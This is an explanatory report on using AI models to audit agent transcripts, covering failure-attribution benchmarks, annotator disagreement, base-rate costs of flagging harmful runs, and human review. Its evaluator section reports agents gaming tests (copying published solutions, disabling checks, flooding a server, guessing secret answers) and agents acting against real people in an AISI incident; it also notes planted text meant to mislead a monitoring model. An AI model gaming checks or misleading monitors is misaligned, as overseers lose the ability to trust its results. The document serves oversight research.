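| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, one step at a time | 32% | 19% |
| Departures from success (Yeh and colleagues, as retested by Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues) | 17% | 10% |
| Error from origin to effect (Qi and colleagues) | 48% | 22% |
| Training on labelled failures (Jin and colleagues) | 45% | 33% |
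| Failed runs without step labels (Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues) | 48% | 34% |
| Unusual steps first, then a judge (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) | 59% | 31% |

The best current results are therefore correct for about half of all runs and a third of the long ones. Small differences between the rows mean little, because the papers used different models and parts of the benchmark. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested on only 29 runs, half of the long ones, so a single run changes the result by more than three percentage points.

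Jin and colleagues report a much higher figure, 91%, on Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, but only after training on other runs from the same collection. Random guessing was right 26% of the time there, so its runs must also be short. A company whose agent does different work shouldn't expect accuracy close to 91%.

Accuracy with a good log could be higher than in the table. Who&When contains only the agents' outputs, and Chen and colleagues found with TraceElephant that having the inputs as well helps a great deal. These tests also predate GPT-6.2 Astra. But nobody has shown a method accurate enough for an investigator to accept its answer without checking.

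A ranked list of steps is more useful than a single answer. In one group of TraceElephant runs, Jin and colleagues' method ranked the decisive step first in 36% of runs and in the top five in 78%. Examining five steps instead of 50 would save an investigator a lot of reading, though they would still need to examine the rest if none of the five explained the failure.

### Why people disagree about the decisive step

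The labels behind these scores are uncertain too. In the study by In and colleagues, three experts worked independently, and all three flagged the same step in only 16% of the cases where anyone flagged one. In 56% of those cases, only one expert flagged the step. In the original Who&When work, the annotators were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

Experts disagree because they have different ideas of what the agent should have done. One might expect it to search the web first, while another might think it reasonable to start by writing code. With the refund, one expert might blame the fourth step, where the agent checked an account number from a ten-month-old note instead of asking the customer. Another might accept that step and blame the fifth, where the agent paid without knowing who owned the account. The usual definition of a decisive error doesn't settle the disagreement,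 because it depends on what would have happened after a correction, which nobody can observe without a replay.

Qi and colleagues' annotators agreed more on customer-service runs (0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on the long programming runs (0.67). Clear company rules probably make it easier to say what an agent should have done.

In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer. That seems partly right, since the models did far better than chance when scored on how well they ranked the steps that any expert had flagged. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 out of 1 on short runs and only 0.44 on long ones, so length remains a problem. Combining the answers of models from different companies improved the rankings. If the models disagree, the investigator has several explanations to test.

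### What evaluators found by reading transcripts

Organizations that test AI models have published the best accounts of searching many runs for problems. They have reason to look because an agent can get a high score by cheating.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2025) built a tool that uses three models to check each transcript for cheating. The models receive the transcript, a list of known ways to cheat on the test, with examples, and information about the intended solution. Each model then reports any suspected cheating with a reason, the relevant message numbers and a confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI counts a detection if the average confidence is at least 5.

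The tool found cases where agents succeeded without solving the task as intended. GPT-5 solved hacking challenges by finding published solutions online in three cases, and o3 did so in one. In another test, several models had to exploit a particular software flaw but found other ways to produce the same effect. GPT-4o, for example, flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding. The model o4-mini passed five of 498 programming tasks with changes, such as disabling a check, that satisfied the tests but did not properly fix the fault.

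Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones, and scores can't show them. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the secret answer to at least one hacking challenge, and none succeeded. CAISI had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported, but warns that the tool may have missed others. It also points out that spot checks can miss rare behaviour, which is why it helps to have models read every record.

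Reading transcripts also helps to explain low scores. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) analysed 6,390 transcripts and found refusals and faulty tool use. The pass rate alone doesn't distinguish an agent that refuses a task from one that can't do it, because both fail.

More recent models still cheat, including all five in an AISI study of hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of 14.1%. AISI has people review transcripts for every capability evaluation it publishes, to check that cheating hasn't raised the scores.

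An agent's own text helps reveal cheating, but not reliably. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and identified 681 runs in which two model judges agreed that the agent had cheated. In 59% of these runs, the agent had written that it saw the shortcut or doubted its method, so a search for such statements would have missed the other 41%.

Reading transcripts after a run does not replace network alarms, because the first warning sometimes comes from outside the transcripts. In July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a hacking evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how agents in the test had acted against real people and organizations from 25 to 28 July. The technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, gives a count of 19 instances across 122 attempts. AISI knows of no resulting harm.

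All these cases come from tests, where evaluators know the task and usually the intended solution. A shop with 100,000 customer conversations has no list of correct outcomes to check them against. The model reading them must infer what should have happened as well as what did, so its error rates could be considerably higher.

### Ten harmful runs in 100,000

Suppose 10 of a company's 100,000 daily runs are harmful. A reading model catches 95% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

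```
harmful runs it flags     0.95 × 10      =   9.5
harmless runs it flags    0.01 × 99,990  ≈ 1,000
share that are harmful    9.5 / 1,009.5  ≈ 0.9%
```

The model classifies 99% of all runs correctly, but the company still gets about 1,000 false alarms for 9 or 10 true ones, so about 99 out of 100 flagged runs are harmless.

Reading the flagged runs at 14 minutes each takes 236 hours a day, which is a full working day for about 30 people. That is far fewer than 2,900 people, but still more than most companies would hire to do it. Reviewers who see a hundred false alarms for every real one may also start to dismiss alarms too quickly.

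The company can add a second check before anyone reads the runs, or have the model read fewer runs. The table assumes that the second check keeps 95% of the harmful runs that reach it. Its last row assumes that 5,000 runs have side effects and that all ten harmful runs are among them.

| Procedure | Harmful runs for people to read | False alarms | Reading time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model reads everything | 9.5 | 1,000 | 236 hours |
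| A second check removes 90% of false alarms | 9 | 100 | 25 hours |
| A second check removes 99% of false alarms | 9 | 10 | 4 hours |
| One model reads only runs with side effects | 9.5 | 50 | 14 hours |

The third row is optimistic if the second check is another model with the same prompt. Both models may wrongly flag the same odd but harmless runs, so a model with a 1% error rate on ordinary runs may have a higher one on runs that another model has already misjudged. A check that uses different evidence is more promising. For refunds, one such check is to compare the buyer with the account owner, which needs no model.

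Restricting the search to runs with side effects also saves money. If each run contains 100,000 tokens of new text and a model costs $1 per million tokens, reading every run once costs $10,000 a day, and reading 5% of them costs $500. But then nobody checks the other 95% for harmful advice.

The company also has to measure its model's error rates. The false-alarm rate is easy to measure, because people read the flagged runs anyway. The share of harmful runs the model misses is much harder to measure. In this example, about one harmful run goes unflagged every two days among nearly 200,000 others, so a random sample of unflagged runs will almost never contain it. The company can test the model on past incidents and staged harmful runs. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, the documentation for an open-source tool that searches transcripts, describes a way to compare a model's findings with people's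 labels. But good results on known kinds of harm are weak evidence that the model will catch kinds nobody has thought of.

### What still needs a person

A model can read run records well enough to decide which ones a person looks at first. A graded score is more useful for this than a yes or no, because a company with enough people to read 50 runs a day can start with the highest scores. *SWE-Marathon* used a graded score in its audit of 1,300 runs, where 0 meant honest work, about 0.3 meant a first suspicious action such as probing the grading program, and 0.85 or more meant a deliberate bypass in the submitted work. Reviewers should also read a few unflagged runs chosen at random, or they will see only the kinds of problem the model already recognizes.

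The model should give step numbers and exact quotations for each finding, so ordinary code can confirm that the quoted words are in the record. The record may also contain text written to mislead the model. For example, a web page that misled the agent could include a line saying the run is harmless. A low suspicion score from the model therefore shouldn't clear a run when other evidence points to a problem. The company should also log the reading model's version, prompt and output, and apply the same privacy rules to its access as to an employee's.

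A person still has to open the record and decide whether harm occurred, whether the proposed cause is correct, and who should be told. A high score doesn't justify closing a customer's account, disciplining an employee or blaming a supplier. Someone also has to investigate a complaint even if the model gave the run a low score, for example when customer 1107 writes that €240 is missing.
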